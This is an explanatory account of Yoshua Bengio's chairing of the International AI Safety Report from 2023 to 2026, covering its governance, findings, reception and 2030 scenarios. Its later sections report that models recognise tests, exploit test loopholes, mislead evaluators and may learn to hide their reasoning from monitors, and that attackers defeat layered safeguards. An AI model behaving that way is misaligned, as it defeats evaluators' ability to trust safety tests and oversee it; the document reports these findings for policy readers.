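# Yoshua Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

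## How the Report was set up, and the interim version of May 2024

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of publications in which independent researchers summarise the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are its best-known form. The UK government commissioned the series in November 2023, with the support of the other governments at its AI Safety Summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two short updates in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

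Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his part in developing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. At the time of his appointment, he was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. Few researchers could question his grasp of the technology, and he worked for a university rather than a company selling AI. His seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also gave a British project some standing beyond Britain.

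### What the governments agreed to

The idea came from Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, whose government held a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that governments could not work together on AI's dangers without a shared understanding of them. He proposed a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries at the summit and modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. On the second day of the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that "the whole international community has agreed" and that Bengio would chair the first report.

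The countries at Bletchley Park agreed only to "support the development" of a report, according to the official statement of that day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio and promised to supply the secretariat. A week later, the government wrote in a statement to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that all the countries present had "welcomed the UK's initiative". The countries did not found an institution, and no government committed to accepting the experts' findings.

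The summit statement lists twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. It limited the report to "frontier AI", which at the summit meant models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The experts were to summarise existing research without doing their own, and to point out where more was needed. They were not to make recommendations on policy or regulation. They also had to publish before the next summit, which turned out to be about six months away.

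### Who writes and who comments

The UK government published the rules for the Report on 1 February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024). They give the Chair the final decision on the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording.

Bengio first settles the scope with advice from the governments' nominees, then appoints a writing group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide the writers. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), had sixteen writers, most of them from universities and research institutes. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank, was lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila was scientific lead. The twenty-six senior advisers, whose views differed, included Stuart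 Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about it.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one member, and the OECD joined later. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* lists many officials and government science advisers, as well as academics and a Sony executive nominated by Japan. Bengio chairs the Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and can only comment on drafts. When the government announced the Panel, Bengio said of the report that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", according to the UK government press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. However, the rules issued the same day gave the nominees no role in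 writing it.

The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), with a smaller part at Mila. It recruits the writers, convenes the Panel, collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits. It also advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policy readers. These tasks don't give it a vote on the wording, but sorting thirty-two sets of comments under time pressure must give it some influence over which ones change the text. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) still listed eight secretariat staff at the UK institute and five at Mila.

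If Panel members disagree with a draft, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The Panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only Bengio and his writers can change the text, though others, including the British government, can ask for changes. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agree to the scientists' complete independence.

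According to a disclaimer at the front, the interim report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The same disclaimer gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report. Bengio answers for the text as an editor does, but nobody can quote it as his personal judgement. The distinction matters because he has published plenty of personal judgements elsewhere.

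The ban on recommendations goes back to Bletchley. The Report justifies it by saying that scientists should describe the risks, while policymakers decide how to weigh them against the benefits and how much caution to show where the evidence is unclear. There is also a political reason, since nominees from Washington and Beijing probably could not have stayed on one panel for a text that told their governments what to do. The Report does not keep to the rule perfectly. Its conclusion offers mild advice, invoking the precautionary principle and inferring from it an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing the risks.

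### How far the likeness to the IPCC goes

The government presented its rules as inspired by the practice of the IPCC. The Report and the IPCC both summarise other people's research, leave the decisions to governments, and are supposed to report where experts disagree. They differ in how their texts are finalised.

At the IPCC, governments have to endorse the result. The IPCC (2024), in its fact sheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?*, distinguishes three levels:

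- Approval: governments go through the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers read, line by line until they agree. The scientists who drafted it take part, to make sure that every change is consistent with the underlying report.
- Adoption: governments go through a Synthesis Report section by section.
- Acceptance: governments endorse the long underlying report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines.

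Before any of this, the authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, for later publication, according to the IPCC's companion fact sheet on its review process (2024).

Governments do not approve the text of Bengio's Report, and the rules of February 2024 do not oblige its writers to answer comments in public. This makes the Report faster to produce and more independent than an IPCC assessment. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts a normal IPCC cycle at five to seven years. A description of AI models would be too old to be useful after that long. The paper also notes that critics have accused the IPCC of publishing overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

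This arrangement gives the Report less political weight. A government that sent one nominee to comment on drafts can cite the disclaimer and disown the Report, which would be harder if it had argued over every sentence of a summary. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which Pouget and colleagues also describe, is a better comparison on this point than the IPCC. Governments commission UNSCEAR's reports and review the drafts, but do not approve them. However, the UN General Assembly acknowledges those reports in resolutions, and the Report had no such backing in 2024.

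Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks. One of the paper's two dozen authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had belonged to the report's writing group, so the praise was not entirely independent. Pouget and colleagues also complained that the participating countries were few and mostly rich; that the writers used only published sources and had no way to take in companies' proprietary data; and that the UK had set the procedures "unilaterally", with full editorial control for the Chair. The UK government later described the procedures as agreed between the Chair and the Panel. For the first version, at least, Pouget and colleagues appear to be right, because the government published the rules on the day it unveiled the Panel.

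### What the interim report found

Seventy-five experts, including the Panel, contributed to the interim report, which Bengio presented at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. By then, the term for its subject had changed from "frontier AI" to "general-purpose AI", which the writers had to define precisely.

They started by separating models from systems. A model is the mathematical core, such as GPT-4. A system is a product that people build around one or more models, such as the ChatGPT app. A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system counts if it rests on such a model, or on a specialised model that developers derived from one. Breadth of tasks is what matters, not the number of media. A model that handles only text qualifies, and so does AlphaFold 3, which works only on the structures of biological molecules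 but does many different things with them. Within this class the writers concentrated on AI at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, so the focus on the frontier survived the change of name. (The 2026 edition narrowed the scope again, to risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities.)

General-purpose AI in this sense is a much weaker notion than "artificial general intelligence", a possible future AI that matches or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The definition also leaves out narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. This excluded autonomous weapons and, as Pouget and colleagues objected, recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect a great many people.

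The interim report attributed most recent progress in capabilities to scaling, which means training models with more computing power ("compute") and data. Training compute for the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, datasets 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of the algorithms between 1.5-fold and threefold. If the trends held, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models of 2023, and would use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently. Multiplying those ranges gives an effective increase of 120-fold to 2,000-fold. Most experts agreed that the models of spring 2024 could help programmers, hold a conversation and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science, but could not reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas.

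The interim report divided the risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from widespread adoption rather than from any single model. It acknowledged that the evidence for them was very uneven. Scams, fake sexual images and bias were well documented. The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and the few available studies on biological weapons did not clearly show that AI helped an attacker more than an internet search would. It described broad consensus that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which society can no longer constrain AI that is causing harm, but sharp disagreement about future systems. It also noted that many economists expected new work to offset job losses, possibly completely.

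The findings on safety methods were bleaker. Developers understood little of how their own models worked internally and tested them mainly by spot checks, which often miss hazards. Outside auditors often lacked the access they needed. Attackers could usually get around a model's safeguards with low to moderate effort, and no known method gave strong assurance against harm.

The experts openly disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". They disagreed mainly about whether more compute and data, plus refinements of existing techniques, would be enough to fix faults such as unreliability and factual error, or whether that would take new breakthroughs. It was also uncertain whether developers could keep scaling, given limits on data, chips, capital and electricity.

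The two positions can overlap, since someone who thinks a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome can still think very rapid progress is possible. A minister reading the executive summary would learn that experts disagreed, but not how many held each view or what odds they gave. This is a serious gap because, by the report's own account, much of the disagreement about risks comes from different expectations about the pace of progress.

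### The Chair's note and the Irish objections

The main text of the interim report ends with two short pieces. In the first, the "Chair's note", Bengio describes the publication's shortcomings in his own voice. He says the short time available led to several difficult decisions about procedure and scope, which left important issues out or covered them only briefly. He then lists improvements for the next report, some firm commitments and others closer to wishes.

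Bengio expects the next report to draw on more of the literature and, in some cases, to indicate how convincing a study is, given its methods. The team had deliberately taken no input from private-sector representatives, to avoid conflicts of interest, and had heard from only a very limited set of civil society organisations. Bengio concedes that excluding companies has a drawback, because they drive most of the progress in AI and the Report cites their research on risk. He therefore invites both groups to submit evidence. He says that the next report will cover AI's environmental impact in greater detail, and that he would like more on the global "AI divide", which keeps people around the world from sharing equally in AI's benefits. He also promises to state more clearly which kinds of AI are in scope.

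The exclusion of companies was incomplete. Bengio could keep company staff out of the drafting, but he had no say over whom governments nominated to the Panel, and Japan's member, Hiroaki Kitano, appears in the list of contributors under Sony Group. This exception was minor because the Panel could only comment.

The second piece, "Differing views", takes up less than a page and contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first he calls the general tone "excessively negative". He grants that the writers describe the future of AI as open, but fears that their language makes the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers will therefore take the work less seriously. In the second he asks for an assessment of how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and of regulatory approaches that might help. He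 also wants the report to cover human rights assessments made before anyone builds or deploys a system, and calls their absence "a significant omission".

The complaint about tone has some force. The mandate covered risks and not benefits, so even a fair summary was going to be a list of things that could go wrong. The request for regulatory approaches is harder to meet. The Report covered technical remedies but not policy interventions, so a rights assessment, which is largely a legal and administrative procedure, fell outside its scope. The silence of the other thirty-one members is weak evidence of agreement, because the rules let them record an objection but never asked them to endorse the text.

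### Which promises the January 2025 report kept

The next publication, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), came out at the end of January 2025, about a month after the date in the original rules. It is best known for the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Readers can also use it to check Bengio's list.

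He kept the promise on consultation. The acknowledgements name nineteen civil society reviewers from several continents and fourteen from industry, including reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, but none from OpenAI. The companies reviewed drafts but did not write them, so the original worry about conflicts of interest still shaped the process. The writers also clarified the definition of a general-purpose model by explaining what "adapting" one means and specifying that it still counts as general-purpose after a developer has tuned it for narrower work.

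The environment section grew from less than two pages to eleven, and it is the best evidence that the team had become stricter about methods. The interim report took the electricity use of the largest training run of 2023, about 40 gigawatt-hours, assumed that it would triple every year, and arrived at 90 terawatt-hours by the end of the decade. The January 2025 report warned against this kind of extrapolation. It noted that global internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, while the electricity use of data centres rose by only 6% because the equipment became more efficient.

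Bengio only partly kept his promise on the AI divide. The section is longer, but it is now titled "Global AI R&D divide" and deals mainly with who can afford to develop AI, whereas his note had been about who benefits from it.

The January 2025 report has no "Differing views" section. Seoighe was still on the Panel, and some passages read like a response to him. The introductory page now states that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, and the key findings end with the statement that people's choices will determine AI's future. The report has no separate section on human rights assessments, whose omission he had called significant.

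## The full report of January 2025

The first full edition of the Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. It has 229 pages before the list of sources. Ninety-six experts contributed: Bengio, thirty-three Panel members, thirty writers and thirty-two senior advisers. The thirty governments and three international organisations behind the Report had nominated the Panel members but not the other contributors. The UK government's press release for the launch, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, made the project sound more intergovernmental than it was by describing "100 world-leading AI experts put forward by 30 countries" and the three organisations.

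The writers asked what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist for reducing them. They kept the interim version's three classes of risk:

- Malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- Malfunctions: unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: disruption of the labour market, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, dependence on a few companies, and harm to the environment, privacy and copyright.

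Each class includes both harms that were already common and harms that nobody had yet seen. On the third question, the report found many techniques but no guarantees. Some nuclear regulators require operators to calculate the probability of an accident and keep it below a set limit, but AI developers had no comparable way to quantify their risks.

### The evidence dilemma

The writers of the *International AI Safety Report* state the "evidence dilemma" in a paragraph, but it rests on four premises:

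1. AI capabilities sometimes advance in leaps, and so do the risks that come with them. Cheating by students with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year.
2. While a risk is emerging, the evidence is incomplete, so nobody can be sure that it will arrive, or that it hasn't arrived already.
3. Protective measures take time to prepare, and some decisions are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies.
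4. Measures that governments take on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

A policymaker therefore has no safe default. Deciding to wait for proof is harmful if the risk is real, and commissioning more research doesn't remove the problem, because the harm may come before the results.

The four premises do not establish that governments should act early. Suppose that a measure costs C, that the risk is real with probability p, and that acting now rather than after proof would prevent harm worth D. Acting now is worthwhile only if p × D is greater than C. The premises show that p is uncertain and that D could be large, but they include no estimates of p, D or C. Someone who thinks the risk very unlikely, or the measure very expensive, can accept all four and still prefer to wait. A ban on releasing a model also needs much stronger grounds than a duty to report test results,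 which is cheap and makes sense even at a low p.

The wording does lean a little towards action. The International AI Safety Report says that early measures might prove useless, but that waiting could leave society unprepared or make protection impossible. Early measures can also do damage. For example, the report's section on cyberattacks warns that restricting research into offensive hacking could weaken a country's defences.

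Companies and governments were already working on two ways to ease the dilemma. In the first, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous capability. One company had promised several layers of defence against misuse once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. This postpones most of the cost until there is evidence of the danger, and the developer has already decided how to respond.

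The other approach is the safety case, which regulators already require for aircraft and medical devices. The developer has to show, with evidence, that the product stays below a maximum level of risk. If that evidence is missing, the model is not released.

Both approaches depend on good tests, but the International AI Safety Report found existing tests inadequate. It described an "evaluation gap", in which a model can pass the available tests and still be unsafe, partly because test conditions differ from the real world. Within days of OpenAI releasing o1 in September 2024, users found ways around the model's safety training. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the promised safeguards never start, and policymakers would still be acting on weak evidence, in this case about whether the tests work.

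### The evidence on biological weapons

By January 2025, a test result had led OpenAI to raise its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report covered the evidence in detail.

Earlier models had given less cause for concern. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 60–75% of questions relevant to biological weapons, but plans made with a range of models were not significantly better than plans people made using only the internet.

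OpenAI then compared o1 with people who had a PhD in a relevant field. Unlike earlier models, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did much better on several tests:

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often evaluators rated its plan for a biological threat above an expert's | not given | 72% |
| How often evaluators preferred its laboratory instructions to an expert's | 55% (GPT-4) | 80% |
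| Accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
| Correct answers to questions about releasing a biological weapon | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% |

The first two rows are preferences, so 50% would mean that evaluators preferred the model's work and the expert's equally often. A score of 72% means that they preferred o1's plans in about seven comparisons out of ten, but it doesn't measure whether either plan would have worked. More worryingly, o1 supplied details that the expert evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

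The International AI Safety Report acknowledged the limits of these results. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, which matters because AI would add most to the danger if it gave many more people the abilities of a few specialists. Besides a good plan, making a weapon takes materials, expertise and skilled physical work. Nobody had published a study of how well novices did in a laboratory with a chatbot's help. The models often left out crucial safety information, such as the point at which an experiment would produce something explosive.

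Some of the gaps will be hard to fill because governments and companies keep much of the evidence secret, and the danger of these weapons often rules out realistic tests. Evaluators also defined "novice" differently, some as any member of the public and others as someone with a degree in biology.

The findings were narrower than they sounded. Milmo (2025) wrote in The Guardian, in *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, that new models could write guides to making pathogens "that surpass PhD-level expertise". The guides had surpassed plans written by people with PhDs, which is a smaller achievement than surpassing their expertise. Milmo added that the guides' usefulness to novices was uncertain. The figures also describe a model from 2024 and don't show what current models can do.

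### Why economists disagreed about jobs

Some economists thought that AI could cause widespread automation and falling wages within ten years. Others did not expect a sudden change in automation or productivity any time soon.

Pessimists about jobs argue that general-purpose AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do many kinds of cognitive work in many industries at once, whereas past automation mostly replaced physical or routine work. One estimate was that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, though this counts jobs that might change, not jobs that will disappear. By some measures, people were taking up AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer or the internet. There was also some early evidence of harm. One study found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had cut writing jobs on an online marketplace by 2% and writers'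 monthly earnings there by 5.2%. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could automate whole workflows and leave workers less time to adjust.

The other side can point out that automation has historically tended to raise average wages in the long run without lasting damage to employment. AI can make workers more productive, and in one study it raised customer service agents' output by 14%. It can also create new tasks, and growth can increase demand for work that machines don't do. Businesses may need decades to reorganise around a new technology, and automation is often too expensive to be worth it. One study found that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over would be cheaper to automate.

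The two sides mainly differ over how fast AI will improve, how much work it will eventually do and how quickly businesses will adopt it. The historical record is a reasonable guide if progress is slow, but a much worse one if AI becomes better than people at most cognitive work, because displaced workers would then have fewer tasks to move to. The 2024 data could not settle the disagreement because they came from systems that still needed a lot of human checking.

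### The Chair's note on o3

The report's cutoff for new evidence was 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page "Chair's note" about them at the front of the report.

The note covers four tests. According to the results announced in December, o3 solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while earlier models had solved about 2%. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and 88% with far more computing power. It also scored about 97% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong mathematics students, and 72% on a version of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Bengio wrote that many experts, including him, had until recently thought the ARC-AGI result was out of reach.

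Bengio concluded that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. The results suggested that developers could overcome some of their models' limits through "inference scaling", giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This is expensive, but R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down.

Bengio also wanted to know how much AI was speeding up its own development. The main text's evidence on this included a set of experiments in which AI agents beat expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours, but lost when both had eight.

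Bengio did not revise any of the risk assessments, because nobody outside OpenAI could yet judge how o3 performed on open-ended work in the real world, and there was no information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote the assessments. A dagger marks the affected passages, including the summary of biological risk and the passage on the evidence dilemma.

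Less than eight weeks passed between the cut-off and publication, but in that time a single announcement made some of the report's main findings out of date. Ministers learned that the assessments lagged behind, but not by how much. Writing faster would help only a little, because readers rely on an annual report for a year. The team later tried to solve the problem with the two Key Updates.

Bengio's guess about the pace of progress was right. Models have since gone far beyond o3's scores, and a year later PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said that capabilities had "continued to improve rapidly", especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work.

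### The reception in Paris

At the launch, Bengio kept to his role as Chair, saying that AI had great potential but also posed significant risks, and that the Report gave policymakers a common basis for understanding them. He was blunter in the days that followed. On 5 February, the Sky News article *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'* (Clarke, 2025) quoted his warning that military and economic races lead to "cutting corners on ethics". The next day he presented the Report at the École normale supérieure in Paris and called for heavier international regulation, according to The Sun's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. The Report could not recommend that, though anyone who heard only the presentation could easily have thought it did.

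Clarke also interviewed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said people had been "deluded" into thinking language models were intelligent. LeCun thought no machine yet understood the physical world nearly as well as a house cat does.

The French government had supported the Report. France had a member on the Panel, and its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, had signed a foreword with her British counterpart that included the line "safety brings trust!" But the summit that France hosted on 10 and 11 February was mostly about investment and opportunity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said there that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

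The Report had almost no visible effect on the outcome of the Paris summit. Fifty-eight countries signed the final declaration, which contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the Report, according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*. The United States and Britain did not sign. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford recounts in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Bengio presented the Report on the second day, but at a side conference that the think tank Renaissance Numérique had organised with Microsoft and other partners (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* complained that discussion of the Report had ended up in "a back room".

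The summit had more effect on companies' voluntary safety commitments. Wildeford notes that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI made new ones shortly before it, and he gives the summit much of the credit. The French company Mistral had promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not produced one.

Some critics questioned the Report's usefulness. The *AI Action Summit report* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, called it long and "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, and reported a former Chinese ambassador's verdict of "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read). The length is a fair complaint about a document for ministers, although the key findings take up only two pages.

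Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* criticised the whole safety agenda more harshly, arguing that the summit had been right to ignore "far-fetched" dangers. This argument is weaker against the Report than against some of the speeches at earlier summits, because much of the Report deals with scams, bias, privacy violations and other harms that had already happened, and it acknowledges broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control.

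Bengio took the opposite view, writing on X that the summit had "missed this opportunity", Axios reported. He said that, according to the science, the major risks were close enough that world leaders needed to take them far more seriously. His own experts had been more divided, with some thinking the gravest risks were decades away and others expecting society-wide harm within a few years. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish Panel member who had objected to the interim version's tone, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* that much of the disagreement had been about how large the risks were and how soon they might arrive.

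## The 2025 updates and the 2026 edition

OpenAI's o3 results had made parts of the January 2025 report out of date before ministers could read it. In October 2025, Bengio's team began publishing "Key Updates", short reports between the annual editions. In his foreword to the first, Bengio wrote that one publication a year was not enough because significant changes in the field could happen within months, "sometimes weeks".

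The schedule did not quite match this. The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the full report, and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, so policymakers received three publications in less than four months. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria were the lead writers of all three.

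### The two Key Updates

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* traced many of the year's biggest gains to what developers did after a model's initial training. Developers had begun to reward models for solving problems correctly, which taught the models to reason at length before answering, as o1 did. Using more computing power when models answered questions brought further gains. Developers also kept building larger models, and the four largest to date all came out in 2025.

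In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. The last figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had announced 72% for o3 in December 2024, but the two probably set up the test differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

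The report also gave reasons to distrust such scores. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found signs that models had memorised some of the problems during training. In another study, reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers reworded the questions. These findings cast more doubt on the size of the gains than on whether models had improved, since scores also rose on Humanity's Last Exam, for which experts wrote new questions.

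*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. Developers increasingly relied on "defence-in-depth", which means stacking imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters when they build it into a product, and monitor how people use it. If each of three layers missed one attack in ten, and the failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through. In practice, a determined attacker can study each layer and design an attack that beats all of them, as some researchers had already shown.

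Companies' own figures showed that attacks on models were succeeding slightly less often over time, but skilled attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard can look strong in a single trial and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

The update's most worrying finding may be that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed models, and that the gap had shrunk. People who run their own copy can avoid the developer's filters and monitoring, and can often undo the safety training. If the gap stays that small, a company that restricts a dangerous capability in its own product may delay wider access to it by less than a year.

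Governments had started to turn some of these practices into rules, for example in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the second version of China's AI safety framework. Most of the rules were too new to judge. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of safeguards remained uncertain.

### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has 156 pages before the references, down from 229 in the first. Over 100 experts contributed again. The industry reviewers now included OpenAI, which had been absent a year earlier.

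Much of the saving came from a narrower scope. The edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. It also has no section on the global divide in AI research or on dependence on a few companies, both of which the January 2025 report covered. Among systemic risks, it keeps the labour market and adds human autonomy, including people's tendency to trust AI's answers without checking them.

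In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report, a decision he says followed extensive consultation. The first is that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The second is that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN Scientific Panel, a separate body that he co-chairs. The introduction links the narrower scope to the evidence dilemma, which is most acute where scientists understand least.

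However, the dropped harms were already affecting people, and leaving them out may encourage ministers to think of AI risk as mainly a future problem. The new scope is also somewhat inconsistent. The report still covers scams and fake sexual images, despite their being among the best-documented harms, but no longer covers environmental impact, even though its future size was very uncertain.

In February 2026 the UN Scientific Panel had not yet reported, so the reply that others would cover the rest was only a promise. The reply became stronger on 1 July, when the panel released a preliminary report. Its seven areas include environmental implications and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but copyright is not among the headings. For the five months in between, governments had a Report that had dropped these subjects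 and did not yet have a UN assessment.

### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

Bengio also added forecasts and scenarios, to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
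| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on longer computer tasks, but is poor at learning new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Works as an expert collaborator on many digital tasks that would take a person a month | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

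Bengio and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible and found little agreement on which was most likely. A minister could fairly complain that this is not much help, because AI might stall or match human workers, and without probabilities nobody can weigh the cost of preparing for either.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. These estimates are precise, but we can infer little from them about the economy or security. A pilot study collected more useful estimates of how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with good track records. Both figures are high enough to justify some preparation.

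The scenarios are useful even without odds, because a government can test a policy against each of them and see if it works in only one. Events can also rule some of them out. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress did not stall at its 2025 level. China Daily quoted Clare as saying policymakers should prioritize understanding a "potentially quite wild situation".

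The Report still does not rate confidence in its findings as the IPCC does. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. They also assign probabilities to certain terms, so "very likely" means at least 90%. In the 2026 edition, the executive summary and the account of methods use no such scale. The writers use phrases such as "most experts agree", and they added a passage on "evidence gaps" to each section. These passages describe missing evidence but do not rate how well supported the remaining findings are.

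### Tests, cyberattacks and jobs

The evaluation gap, the difference between how AI performs in tests and in real use, had widened since the January 2025 report described it. Tests could make AI look more useful than it was. In one study, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Tests could also make AI look safer than it was, because models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test.

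Safety tests sample a model's behaviour, and evaluators assume that the model will behave the same way after release. If the model can recognise a test, a good result could mean either that it is safe or that it behaves well only when tested, and more tests of the same kind can't show which. Developers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but Bengio and colleagues had warned in the second Key Update that training a model on what its overseers find there may teach it to hide its reasoning. According to the first Key Update, the evidence that models mislead evaluators came mostly from a small number of laboratory studies, so it was unclear how often this happened elsewhere.

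The best-known figure on cyberattacks comes from a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Organisers can calculate that percentage only if they know how many vulnerabilities there are, so the agent might do better or worse on software whose flaws nobody has counted. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, but defenders can also use it to find and repair flaws in their software first. Bengio and his colleagues did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

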